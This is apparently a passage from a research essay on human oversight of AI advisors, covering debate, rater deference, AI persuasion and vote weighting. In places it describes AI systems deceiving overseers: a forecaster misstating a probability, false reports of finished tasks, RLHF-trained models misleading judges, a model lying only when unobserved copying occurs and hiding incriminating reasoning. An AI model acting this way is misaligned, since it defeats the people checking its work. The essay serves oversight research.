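Some individuals may be exceptions. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study that used questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 100, where lower is better, people alone averaged 14.7 and AI models alone averaged 5.5. Nine people who worked through the questions in a back-and-forth with a model averaged 3.8, close to the market's 3.5. Another nine, who used a model to check a guess they had already made, averaged 31.7, worse than people without AI. Ming grouped the participants afterward by how they had worked, so the study can't show that teaching people the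 better method would help.

Forecasting is also an easy case for oversight, because anyone can score the advisors once the outcome is known. Even so, a dishonest forecaster with an excellent record could misstate one important probability. If it reported a 5% chance of a disaster when it believed the chance was 30%, the disaster would probably not happen and nobody would discover the lie.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, which say what will happen if something else does, among the types where AI ability remains uncertain. Many safety questions take this form, and some never get an answer. For example, a developer who asks whether a model would misbehave if released, and then decides not to release it, will never find out whether the forecast was right.

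### Mistakes that survive human review

Training can also make an AI's remaining mistakes harder for people to see. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), develops this argument. It considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research into making the next generation of AI safe. The agents' work contributes to an overall assessment of whether the next model is secretly pursuing aims of its own, and the developer releases the model if the assessment is good enough.

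Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. People may still judge fuzzy tasks well. Most of us can tell whether a picture shows a bus, for example, without being able to define a bus. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much a model's good behaviour in a test reveals about its behaviour in situations too dangerous to test.

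On those tasks, as with reward hacking, training on human approval leaves the mistakes that people don't notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in every 1,000 reports, and reviewers notice 80 of them. Training then eliminates nine tenths of the noticeable mistakes and none of the others. The agent now makes only 28 mistakes, but reviewers notice just eight of them, so their detection rate has fallen from 80% to 29%. They can correct the agent on 0.8% of reports, down from 8%, when they could correct it on 2.8% if they noticed every mistake.

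None of this requires the agent to be dishonest. Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside and assume that the agents have no hidden aims.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect that agents may produce more research than people can read carefully, or rely on arguments that no human can follow. Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher wouldn't, such as naming a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being examined. Bowkis and colleagues think reviewers may overlook such mistakes because they don't expect them. This partly conflicts with the case for mixing, in which unfamiliar AI errors are a chance for humans to help. Both can be right, because the problem with the file name is obvious once somebody points it out. A reviewer with a list of known AI mistakes might catch it easily, while a reviewer looking for ordinary human slips would miss it.

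The evidence for the central claim is still indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible coding tasks 29% of the time. But people caught those false reports, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many such errors are currently easy to catch. They expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

Scientists have often shared a mistaken belief for long periods, as nineteenth-century physicists did when they thought light travelled through an ether. Physicists were able to correct that mistake because later experiments exposed it. A developer who wrongly concludes that a dangerous model is safe may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

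The argument applies to AI raters as much as to human ones, so it doesn't favour replacing people with AI. It suggests that developers should keep some reviewers, and some methods of review, out of training so that the model has had no chance to adapt to them. This helps only if those reviewers have different blind spots from the reviewers who supplied the training signal, and people have many blind spots in common.

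### How much human error a debate can tolerate

Debate between two AI systems is one proposal for helping a judge who knows less than they do. If an argument has 100 steps and a person judges each step correctly 95% of the time, the person has less than a 1% chance of judging all 100 correctly. If one AI defends the argument and the other has to name the step it disputes, the person judges only that step and is right 95% of the time, provided the second AI picked the right step.

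The developer can reduce random human errors by asking several people, but that doesn't help if people are systematically wrong about the disputed step. In a post for UK AISI, Geoffrey Irving asks how a debate could still work despite such errors. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions those are.

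In his protocol, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose a set of questions on which he can replace the human answer with anything he likes. The limit on this power is

Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

where R(x) = 1 means that question x is in Bob's set. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that holds up whichever set Bob chooses. An argument that depends on one human answer will fail, because Bob will rewrite that answer. An argument with several separate lines of support can succeed if Bob's limit stops him from rewriting them all. The protocol therefore tolerates systematic error on a fraction ε of questions, at the cost of rejecting true claims whose support is too fragile.

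How often people are wrong depends on which questions they are asked. Suppose they are wrong on 1% of a million ordinary questions. Debaters in training may learn to steer every argument towards those 10,000 questions. People could then be right 99% of the time in ordinary life and wrong on nearly every question they face in a debate. A developer can avoid this mismatch by measuring the human error rate, ε, on questions that actually come up in debates, which are easy to collect. But the assumption that people are rarely wrong is much harder to justify when skilled debaters have selected the questions.

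A commenter also pointed out that any particular claim depends on only a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob might rewrite every relevant answer without exceeding his limit, and Alice could then win hardly anything. It was also unclear how to measure ε without an answer key. One suggestion was to give a sample of questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and compare their answers. Another was to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work and then lower it a little. The second method bases the safety margin on what keeps the debates useful, which need not reflect how often people are wrong.

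Experiments with human judges are moderately encouraging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar developments in science and technology. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could ask it questions (51.3% before and 48.8% after), so the improvement seems to have come from having an opponent.

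Debate did little for most of the weaker AI judges, and it appeared to lower the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85% to 79%, although the drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't assume a weaker model can stand in for a human judge. People learned more from the debates than the AI judges did, but they were still less accurate. On questions with two possible answers, they were wrong 42% of the time after the debates, far more often than Claude Sonnet 4 even after its drop.

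### What a weaker judge can check

A weaker judge does best when checking an answer takes much less skill than finding it. Few people could find the two large primes that multiply to a given 300-digit number, but anyone with suitable software can multiply a proposed pair and compare the result. As with a formal proof, the check works even if the AI that supplied the answer is untrustworthy. A person who can't tell whether a legal argument is sound can still check whether the cases it cites exist and contain the quoted words.

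Tests of computer code work the same way. If a program is supposed to reject negative payments and accepts one, it has a fault, no matter how convincing its author's explanation. Passing the test proves much less, because a dishonest author may know which inputs the reviewer will try. A reviewer can make cheating harder by choosing inputs at random and keeping them secret, but these tests will almost certainly miss a back door that opens for only one password.

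People can also check an AI's written reasoning if they have access to it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* removed the agents' reasoning from the transcripts after finding that it would have made deception too easy to spot. People might therefore oversee AI much better in practice than the SHADE-Arena score suggests, as long as models write down what they are really doing. But an AI that knew people were reading its reasoning could learn to leave out the incriminating parts.

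Another approach is to split a hard question into parts. According to Bowkis and colleagues, this helps only if each part is easier for people to judge correctly than the whole, and some parts may be just as hard. One part of a safety assessment might be judging how far an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model applies to a large one, and experts disagree about such questions. Splitting can also leave out the main issue, as when GPT-5-mini divided the work on the deception transcripts into subtasks and omitted whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

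The separately checked parts then have to be combined into an overall conclusion. Ten experiments may each suggest that a model is safe while all relying on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. A person could check every experiment, find nothing wrong, and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

People can sometimes expose a fault in a system that is much better than they are. Computer programs have beaten the best human players at the board game Go for years. But in February 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the strongest programs, without a computer's help during play. He got it to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring, a danger a competent human would have noticed. The trick also worked on another leading program, Leela Zero, so consulting a second program would have given little protection.

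KataGo's developers have since trained it on positions of this kind. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues tested three defences for Go programs, including such training and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the original trick, but newly trained attacking programs beat all three.

Pelrine had two advantages that a human overseer may lack. The rules of Go determine who has won, so he didn't need KataGo or anyone else to agree that it had blundered. Researchers had also trained another program to search for KataGo's weaknesses, and Pelrine learned how to beat it by studying that program's games. A developer could do the same by having one AI search for another's weaknesses and asking people to confirm them, as long as the findings are in a form people can check.

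## How AI influence makes human advisors less independent

Suppose an AI advisor is wrong on 5% of questions and a human on 30%, independently, so that both are wrong on 1.5%. Now suppose the human copies the AI's answer on a random half of the questions. On that half, both are wrong whenever the AI is, which is 5% of the time. On the other half, they are still both wrong 1.5% of the time. The overall rate of joint failure is therefore 3.25%, more than double what it was. In general,

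P(both fail) = p_A × (c + (1 − c) × p_H)

where p_A and p_H are the error rates of the AI and the unaided human, and c is the share of questions on which the human copies.

The AI's influence raises the human's accuracy from 70% to 82.5%, because the AI is the more accurate of the two, but it also halves the share of questions on which the human corrects the AI, from 3.5% to 1.75%. Those corrections are the reason for having a human in the pool, so a developer who looked only at the human's accuracy would mistakenly think that things had improved.

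Copying the AI does no harm on questions the human would have got wrong anyway. But copying a dishonest AI can do much more harm than the formula implies. If the AI could tell when the human was copying, it could lie only then, and the human would never catch the lies.

Human advisors may copy AI answers because a developer shows them AI output, or because they secretly hand their work to a chatbot. An AI may also talk them out of an opinion they formed on their own.

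### Raters who see AI output

Developers often assist human raters by showing them AI output before they judge. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (the Sampura study) compared raters who worked alone with raters who had one of two kinds of assistance. In one, Claude Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks, answered the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

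Neither kind of AI help changed overall accuracy much. Committees of three were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the subtasks. But both kinds lowered accuracy on questions that the model got wrong and raised it on questions that the model got right. With Sonnet's candidates, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on the rest. With Gemini's subtasks, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions Gemini got wrong and rose by 11.5 points on the rest.

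If copying caused the whole fall, the committees in effect copied on 40% to 44% of questions, close to the 50% in the example. Sonnet and the committee both failed on about 28% of all questions, up from 22%.

The groups in this comparison may have differed in ability, however, because the researchers ran the conditions as separate studies on Prolific and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. The assistants also couldn't search the web, although the models whose errors the researchers counted could on two of the datasets. On one of these, whose questions require a web search, the candidate answers lowered the committees' accuracy by 26.3 points. Some of the damage may therefore have come from unusually bad suggestions.

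Other details do point to deference. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deceptive messages, and 16% of the time on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. They would have done better by choosing at random. They didn't know which candidate Sonnet ranked first, so its rationales may have influenced them, though the wrong answer may have looked better to people even without the rationales.

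The household robot tasks show how this could do harm. When a plan spelled out an unsafe task in detail, committees judged it correctly 89.7% of the time without assistance, 84.9% with subtasks, and 81.2% with candidate answers. Committees with candidate answers therefore missed nearly twice as many of these unsafe plans as unaided committees. They also judged safe plans more accurately, so assistance seems to have made them more willing to approve plans in general.

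*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found a milder effect. Its raters saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, on the questions where the model was least confident. On the 122 test questions, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. About two thirds of the improvement came from questions the model got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Accuracy on the questions it got wrong rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

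The paper calls this overreliance, although the raters did no worse on the model's mistakes than people without help. Overreliance strictly means following a wrong AI answer when one would have done better alone. These raters accepted good suggestions without missing more errors, perhaps because they would have corrected few of those errors on their own. The researchers noticed that raters tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on tedious tasks, where raters used them as a shortcut.

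### Which parts of the help do the damage

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a DeepMind paper, identifies which parts of an AI's output mislead people. Its fact-checking assistant breaks a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects relevant quotations, explains what they imply, and gives a verdict with a confidence score. Because these stages are separate, the researchers could show raters some and hide others.

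They divided Prolific raters into ten non-overlapping groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, eight each saw a different selection from the assistant's output, and the last saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, like a very short debate. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. It got about four in ten of them wrong, so raters had many errors to correct.

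The table compares three of the groups. The figure of 45% and the last column follow from the accuracies that the team reported.

| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall | Rater and AI both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 15% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 14% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 22% |

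Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did slightly better overall than raters without help, but they were a much worse safeguard. When the AI was wrong, they were also wrong more than half the time. Showing only the verdict and confidence score also caused over-reliance. Showing the verdict alone had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

The search results and quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. No other selection of material did both. The AI's research was evidently useful even when its conclusion was wrong. Raters who saw two opposing arguments did not over-rely on the AI, but they did no better than raters without help. They had about twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it.

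Carelessness does not explain the over-reliance well. Every assisted rater saw warnings that the output might be misleading. The team also offered some further groups a bonus of an hour's pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. With the bonus, unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong was 67.1%, compared with 61.4% without it, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much.

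The benefit of the quotations didn't last. When the researchers later retested the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, apparently through practice. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence now made raters less accurate than those working unaided. The quotations had probably supplied research that the raters learned to do for themselves. A developer who tests a form of assistance on newcomers could therefore be wrong about its effect on the same people a few months later.

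### When human labels become the model's labels

AI assistance can also distort the measurements a developer would use to detect a problem. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people marked which themes appeared in quotations from community conversations. In the main set, New Yorkers discussed vaccines and the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people labelled each of 200 quotations, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

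When people worked alone, they chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions first, they chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. The increase was about as large when the suggestions were labeled as coming from AI. People didn't work faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident in their answers.

Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the human labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds labels that people rejected or omits labels that they chose. The same model scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions.

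These labels are partly a matter of opinion, so moving towards the model's choices isn't always a mistake. But the change affected what a reader would learn about the community. People working alone found four quotations in which a speaker based decisions about vaccines on data, while people with suggestions found nineteen. The suggestions also made annotators agree more, which researchers usually treat as a sign that labels are reliable. A developer who used assisted raters to check a model could therefore see high scores and strong agreement when the raters were no longer judging independently.

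People who do well with an AI's help may also be deferring to it sensibly rather than overseeing it. *Confirmation bias* re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in which people who talked to a language model beat both the model and unaided people on factual exam questions. People sent fewer messages on questions they got right than on those they got wrong (4.5 on average, against 5.6) and did best when they sent none, which counts against the Bowman team's suggestion that they succeeded by questioning the model closely. They may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. This improves accuracy, but it lets people catch the model's errors only on questions they could already answer, and there are fewer of those as the work gets harder.

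### Raters who pass on AI answers as their own

A rater may also give the whole job to an AI. Then c is 1 in the opening example, and joint failure returns to 5%, the same as with no human. The developer is worse off than with openly assisted raters because the records still label the judgment as human.

How often this happens depends heavily on the task. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that up to 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another website for small paid jobs, used language models when asked to summarise text. Summarising is slow for a person and easy for a chatbot, so the figure is probably a poor guide to quicker tasks.

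Peer review has the same problem. The trap that ICML's organisers set in 2026 caught only reviewers who had uploaded the paper to a model and left the telltale phrases in. Nature reported a broader estimate in November 2025. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, judged 21% of reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) to be entirely AI-generated. Such software makes mistakes, but if the figure is right and these reviews are spread randomly across papers, about one in nine papers with three reviews would have at least two written by AI. A hidden instruction in one of those papers could sway most of its reviews if it worked on the models.

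Detection software looks for patterns in wording, so it can't help when a rater only ticks a box. Zhang and colleagues propose a method for that case which doesn't need the right answers. The developer first asks an AI the same questions and groups them by its answers. Within each group, the developer calculates

score = agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions

for each worker and a randomly chosen colleague.

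Suppose workers are judging whether online comments are abusive, and an AI has called 100 of them abusive when 20 are harmless. Two careful workers who spot all 20 agree on every comment. If we compare one worker's answer on one comment with the other's answer on a different, randomly chosen comment, they agree about 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Each worker's score is the difference between these two rates, or 0.32. A worker who copies the AI calls every comment abusive, and so agrees with a careful colleague 80% of the time whether or not the two answers are about the same comment, and scores zero.

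A mixed pool needs its human members to contribute information that the AI doesn't already have, and the score measures almost exactly that. An honest worker who happened to think just like the AI would also score close to zero. Accusing that worker of cheating would be unfair, but they would add no more protection than someone who copied the AI's answers.

The method works best if the workers are copying the developer's AI. Zhang and colleagues checked this with five language models and two sets of human labels on subjective questions. When the developer's answers and the copied answers came from the same model, the human workers' answers still had more in common with one another than the copied answers did. They then added simulated cheats and found that their method identified them more reliably across mixed crowds than the alternatives they tried.

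However, those cheaters were lazy, copying some answers and giving honest or random ones elsewhere. A more cunning worker could think about every question and then choose when to report the AI's answer. Zhang and colleagues expect that catching this might require checking many answers against the truth. A bribed rater would have good reason to cheat this way, rating ordinary items honestly and cheating only to approve the few that the briber cares about.

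### Persuading people who already have an opinion

Even a rater who has formed an independent judgment may not keep it after talking to an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had chosen the policies, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

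The AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points compared with a non-political chat. They beat the debaters by 4.6 points and professional fundraisers by 5.9. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups who talked to human persuaders. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had once collected for the same charity raised it by less than 7 pence.

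The AI seems to have beaten the debaters by writing more. It wrote messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had since received extra coaching.

Most importantly for oversight, people couldn't tell when the claims were false. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of them were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). An AI seeking approval for a bad plan could therefore use false reasons with little risk, unless somebody checked them.

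In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring for elections, but less so for an overseer who must approve or refuse an action within the hour. Raters also cannot simply avoid an AI's arguments, because reading its explanation of an answer is often part of their job.

An older experiment comes closer to the task of deciding whether a piece of code is safe than the studies of political opinions and charitable gifts do. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models to win approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether the models' answers were right. Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming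 problems, although nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone. The models were small by today's standards and the judges had little time, so the sizes of these effects are a poor guide to current systems. But the results match what Bowkis and colleagues expect when training removes only the mistakes that people notice.

### Have AI errors spread to human forecasters?

Outside experiments, it is much harder to tell whether people have absorbed an AI's mistakes. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. For each question, he compared the community's last forecast before 1 November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023, and checked whether the community had moved towards the forecasts of three language models.

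It had, with a correlation of 0.20. But the models' forecasts tended to be in the direction of what actually happened, and so does news. People who had never used a chatbot would therefore have moved the same way as events unfolded. Spiro separated the two influences with the equation

change in forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + β₂ × (model's forecast − old forecast)

where β₂ measures movement towards the models beyond movement towards the truth. The estimate was 0.023, which would mean that the community had closed about 2% of its distance from the models. It was not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.36).

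The study found no sign that AI errors had passed into human forecasts, but it would probably have missed a small effect. If the true effect was as large as the estimate, a test with 179 questions had only a 23% chance of detecting it, and Spiro calculates that about 500 questions would be needed. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models at the time, so they had little reason to copy them. The site takes the median of forecasts, so a few people copying the models would barely change the result.

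The study's timing is also a problem. The second set of forecasts came only a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and the study measured movement towards later models, whose forecasts may not resemble ChatGPT's in early 2023. AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals, so people have much better reasons to consult them, and the result is weak evidence of how independent human forecasts are today.

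### Asking for a judgment first

One remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. In *Beyond AI advice*, though, wrong advice still led people to abandon a fifth of their correct initial answers.

The main experiment in *Confirmation bias* suggests that the remedy is weak when people know little about the subject. In it, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question they gave a probability, saw GPT-4's answer, gave a second probability, researched online without AI for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.

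Seeing GPT-4's answer made participants more confident in it, and so did researching it, even when the answer was wrong. The research helped somewhat, since they moved less towards wrong answers than right ones, but their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, no better than if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave. Many seem to have looked for something that contradicted the AI and, when they found nothing, taken that as confirmation. One participant wrote about a wrong answer, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Half the participants also had a list of research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its work, but the list did not improve their results.

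Everyone in this experiment gave a first judgment, so we can't tell whether people would have deferred even more without one, but giving one didn't stop them from deferring later. A developer could avoid the problem by using the first answers in the final decision. Here that would have achieved little, because the first answers, though independent of the AI, were barely better than guesses. On average, people gave the right answer a probability of about 54%. Recording first judgments is much more useful in work that people can do reasonably well alone, such as recognising an unsafe household task.

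### Showing evidence but no verdict

The fact-checking experiments give good reason to show raters quotations and hide the AI's conclusion, at least while the raters are inexperienced. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* recommends trying this on safety tasks but does not test it.

However, an AI that gives no verdict can still influence people. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI tries to talk people out of conspiracy theories. In one version, the researchers did not ask the AI to persuade anyone, but it could still offer relevant facts and counterarguments. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 11.6 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as when the AI was trying to persuade. The effect was much smaller only when the AI had to argue without evidence. Most of the persuasive effect seems to come from facts, whatever the AI's goal.

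That is welcome if the facts are true and fairly chosen. In the DeepMind experiments, software checked that every quotation appeared in the search results, so the assistant couldn't invent one, but it could still have left out the most important source. An honest assistant will sometimes do this by accident, and the raters evidently coped. None of these studies tested a dishonest assistant that systematically chose genuine quotations to support a false conclusion. A developer could reduce this risk by having a different AI, or an ordinary search engine, collect the evidence. In the fact-checking study, though, raters who saw search results without selected quotations did no better than raters with no help.

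Limiting how much the AI writes may also help, but the evidence conflicts. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, restricting the AI to human length and speed made it about 4 points less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, asking the AI to be brief halved the length of its conversations without detectably reducing their effect.

Telling people what the AI is trying to do looks more promising than telling them that it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were persuaded less when they first saw a card disclosing the chatbot's aim and exact instructions before a political conversation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a small amount of teaching also gives some protection. Both remedies suit cases where a person has told the AI to persuade. If an AI had developed a hidden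 aim during training, its developer would not know about the aim and so could not disclose it.

### Keeping the channels separate

The surest way to keep people from copying an AI rater is to hide its answers from them and combine the two sets of judgments afterwards. People lose the AI's help, but the developer keeps their corrections. In the Sampura data, unaided committees corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of questions, compared with about 7% for committees that saw its candidate answers. The extra corrections are probably worth a little lost accuracy elsewhere when the pool's purpose is to catch AI mistakes.

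Separation works only if people do the work themselves. Some of the supposedly unaided raters in these studies may have consulted a chatbot. For dangerous decisions, a developer might need people to work on computers without chatbot access. That is practical for a few reviewers approving an agent's riskiest actions, but much less practical for thousands of people working from home.

Separate channels also don't stop the work under review from influencing the human rater. A rater who never sees an AI rater's opinion still has to read the answer or plan, which another AI wrote. If that AI has learned to write convincingly, it can mislead the human directly, and perhaps the AI rater as well. Separate channels would not have protected the people in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, because they saw only the work they were judging.

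A developer can measure how often raters copy an AI by planting AI answers that are known to be wrong and randomly choosing which raters see them. If raters catch 70% of the errors when working alone and 35% after seeing the AI's answer, they are in effect copying the AI half the time. This result applies only to errors like the planted ones. An AI that had learned which arguments those raters find convincing could probably get them to copy it more often than they did in the test.

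## Whom to believe when human and AI advisors disagree

A majority vote among advisors can be wrong on many questions even when at least one advisor has the right answer to almost all of them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen language models on 305 multiple-choice questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. But a majority vote among the models was right on only 84.3%, while the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5% on its own.

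The vote did badly because the models shared their mistakes. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The fifteen models were right about 75% of the time on average, and if their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right on about 98% of questions. The vote still beat eleven of the fifteen models, so it would have helped a developer who didn't know which model was best.

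Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answer but that no rule can recover it without an answer key. Both claims seem too strong. Each question had four options, so at least one of fifteen models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. High oracle accuracy in a pool that large therefore doesn't show that any model knew the answer. The researchers tested only one rule, a simple majority vote, which counts the worst model's vote as much as the best one's.

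### Weighing advisors by their accuracy

Suppose a question has two possible answers, yes and no, which are equally likely before anyone speaks. An advisor who is right with probability p says yes. That is p / (1 − p) times as likely to happen if the answer really is yes as if it is no. If the advisors' errors are independent, we can multiply these ratios together, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. Each advisor therefore gets a weight of

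w = log(p / (1 − p))

and the pool adopts whichever answer has the larger total weight behind it. This is always the more probable answer, so no other rule is right more often. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, credit the result to a 1979 proof by Shapley and to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*.

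The table gives the weights in natural logarithms. A human who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85, and the last column shows how many such humans must agree to overrule one AI.

| Accuracy of the AI | Weight of the AI | Humans needed to overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 4 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 9 |

The weighted rule can make good use of weak advisors. Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one of the better members alone. Weighted voting raises this to 92.7% by letting the two better members decide when they agree and letting the other three break the tie when they don't.

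If the two better members are AI systems and the other three are humans, the humans affect the outcome only when the AI systems disagree. If a fault makes both AI systems give the same wrong answer, there is no tie, so the humans' answers don't count in exactly the case the developer included them for.

The trouble arises partly because the formula assumes that advisors err independently. In the earlier example of ten AI advisors that each err on 10% of questions, their separate weights add up to 22, and overruling them would take 26 humans. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating advisors with correlated errors as a single bloc and giving it one weight, based on how often the bloc is right. The ten AI advisors have a 5% chance of failing together, so as a bloc they are right about 95% of the time. Four humans can then overrule them.

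That is a large improvement, but it depends on the developer knowing about the 5%. *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, by Berend and Sapir, calls the assumption that a group knows its members' accuracy very restrictive. The assumption is especially doubtful here, because developers estimate accuracy from ordinary questions. If the fault hasn't yet appeared, or if a dishonest AI behaves well while building a reputation, the bloc may have a record of 99.9%, and nine humans will have to agree to overrule it. When the AI finally lies, its accuracy on that question is zero, but its vote is still weighted by its record on the others.

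Learning the weights from the pool's own decisions can make this worse. Guo (2023), in *Multi-Advisor Dynamic Decision Making*, proposes a method that doesn't need known correct answers. It combines the advisors' answers, treats the result as evidence of the truth, and gives more weight to the advisors who agreed with that result. In Guo's tests, the method was more accurate than a simple majority. But if ten faulty AI advisors keep outvoting one sound human, such a method will lower the human's weight with each disagreement.

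### The price of a veto

Giving each advisor a veto avoids having to decide how much weight each one gets, because one honest advisor can block a bad action however many others approve it. But every mistaken objection also blocks something useful.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous, and a shared fault leads every AI advisor to approve all ten. A human with a veto judges each action correctly 70% of the time. On average the human stops seven of the dangerous actions, along with 2,997 safe ones, or about 428 safe actions for each dangerous one. The veto is worth having if

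H / C > (1 − r) × f / (r × d)

where H is the harm a dangerous action does, C is the cost of blocking a safe one, r is the share of actions that are dangerous, and d and f are the shares of dangerous and safe actions that the human blocks. If each needless block costs $50 in delay, the veto pays for itself once the average dangerous action would cost more than about $21,400. For an agent that can move large sums of money, that is easily true. For one that books meeting rooms, it isn't.

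Giving vetoes to two more people who err independently would raise the number of dangerous actions stopped from 7 to 9.7. But the three would also block 6,563 safe actions, about two thirds of the total, making the agent nearly useless. A developer would probably gain more from one careful reviewer than from three hasty ones.

The size of the possible harm can also turn a weighted vote into a veto. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, the human is right 70% of the time, and an action is as likely to be safe as dangerous before either speaks. If the AI approves and the human objects, the odds that the action is safe are about 8 to 1. If both approve, they are about 44 to 1. When a dangerous action does twenty times as much harm as blocking a safe one, the developer should act only if both approve, which in practice gives the human a veto despite being much less accurate than the AI. Nitzan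 and Paroush (1984) work out the general case in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, where the majority a group should require depends on its preference for the status quo, its members' ability and its size.

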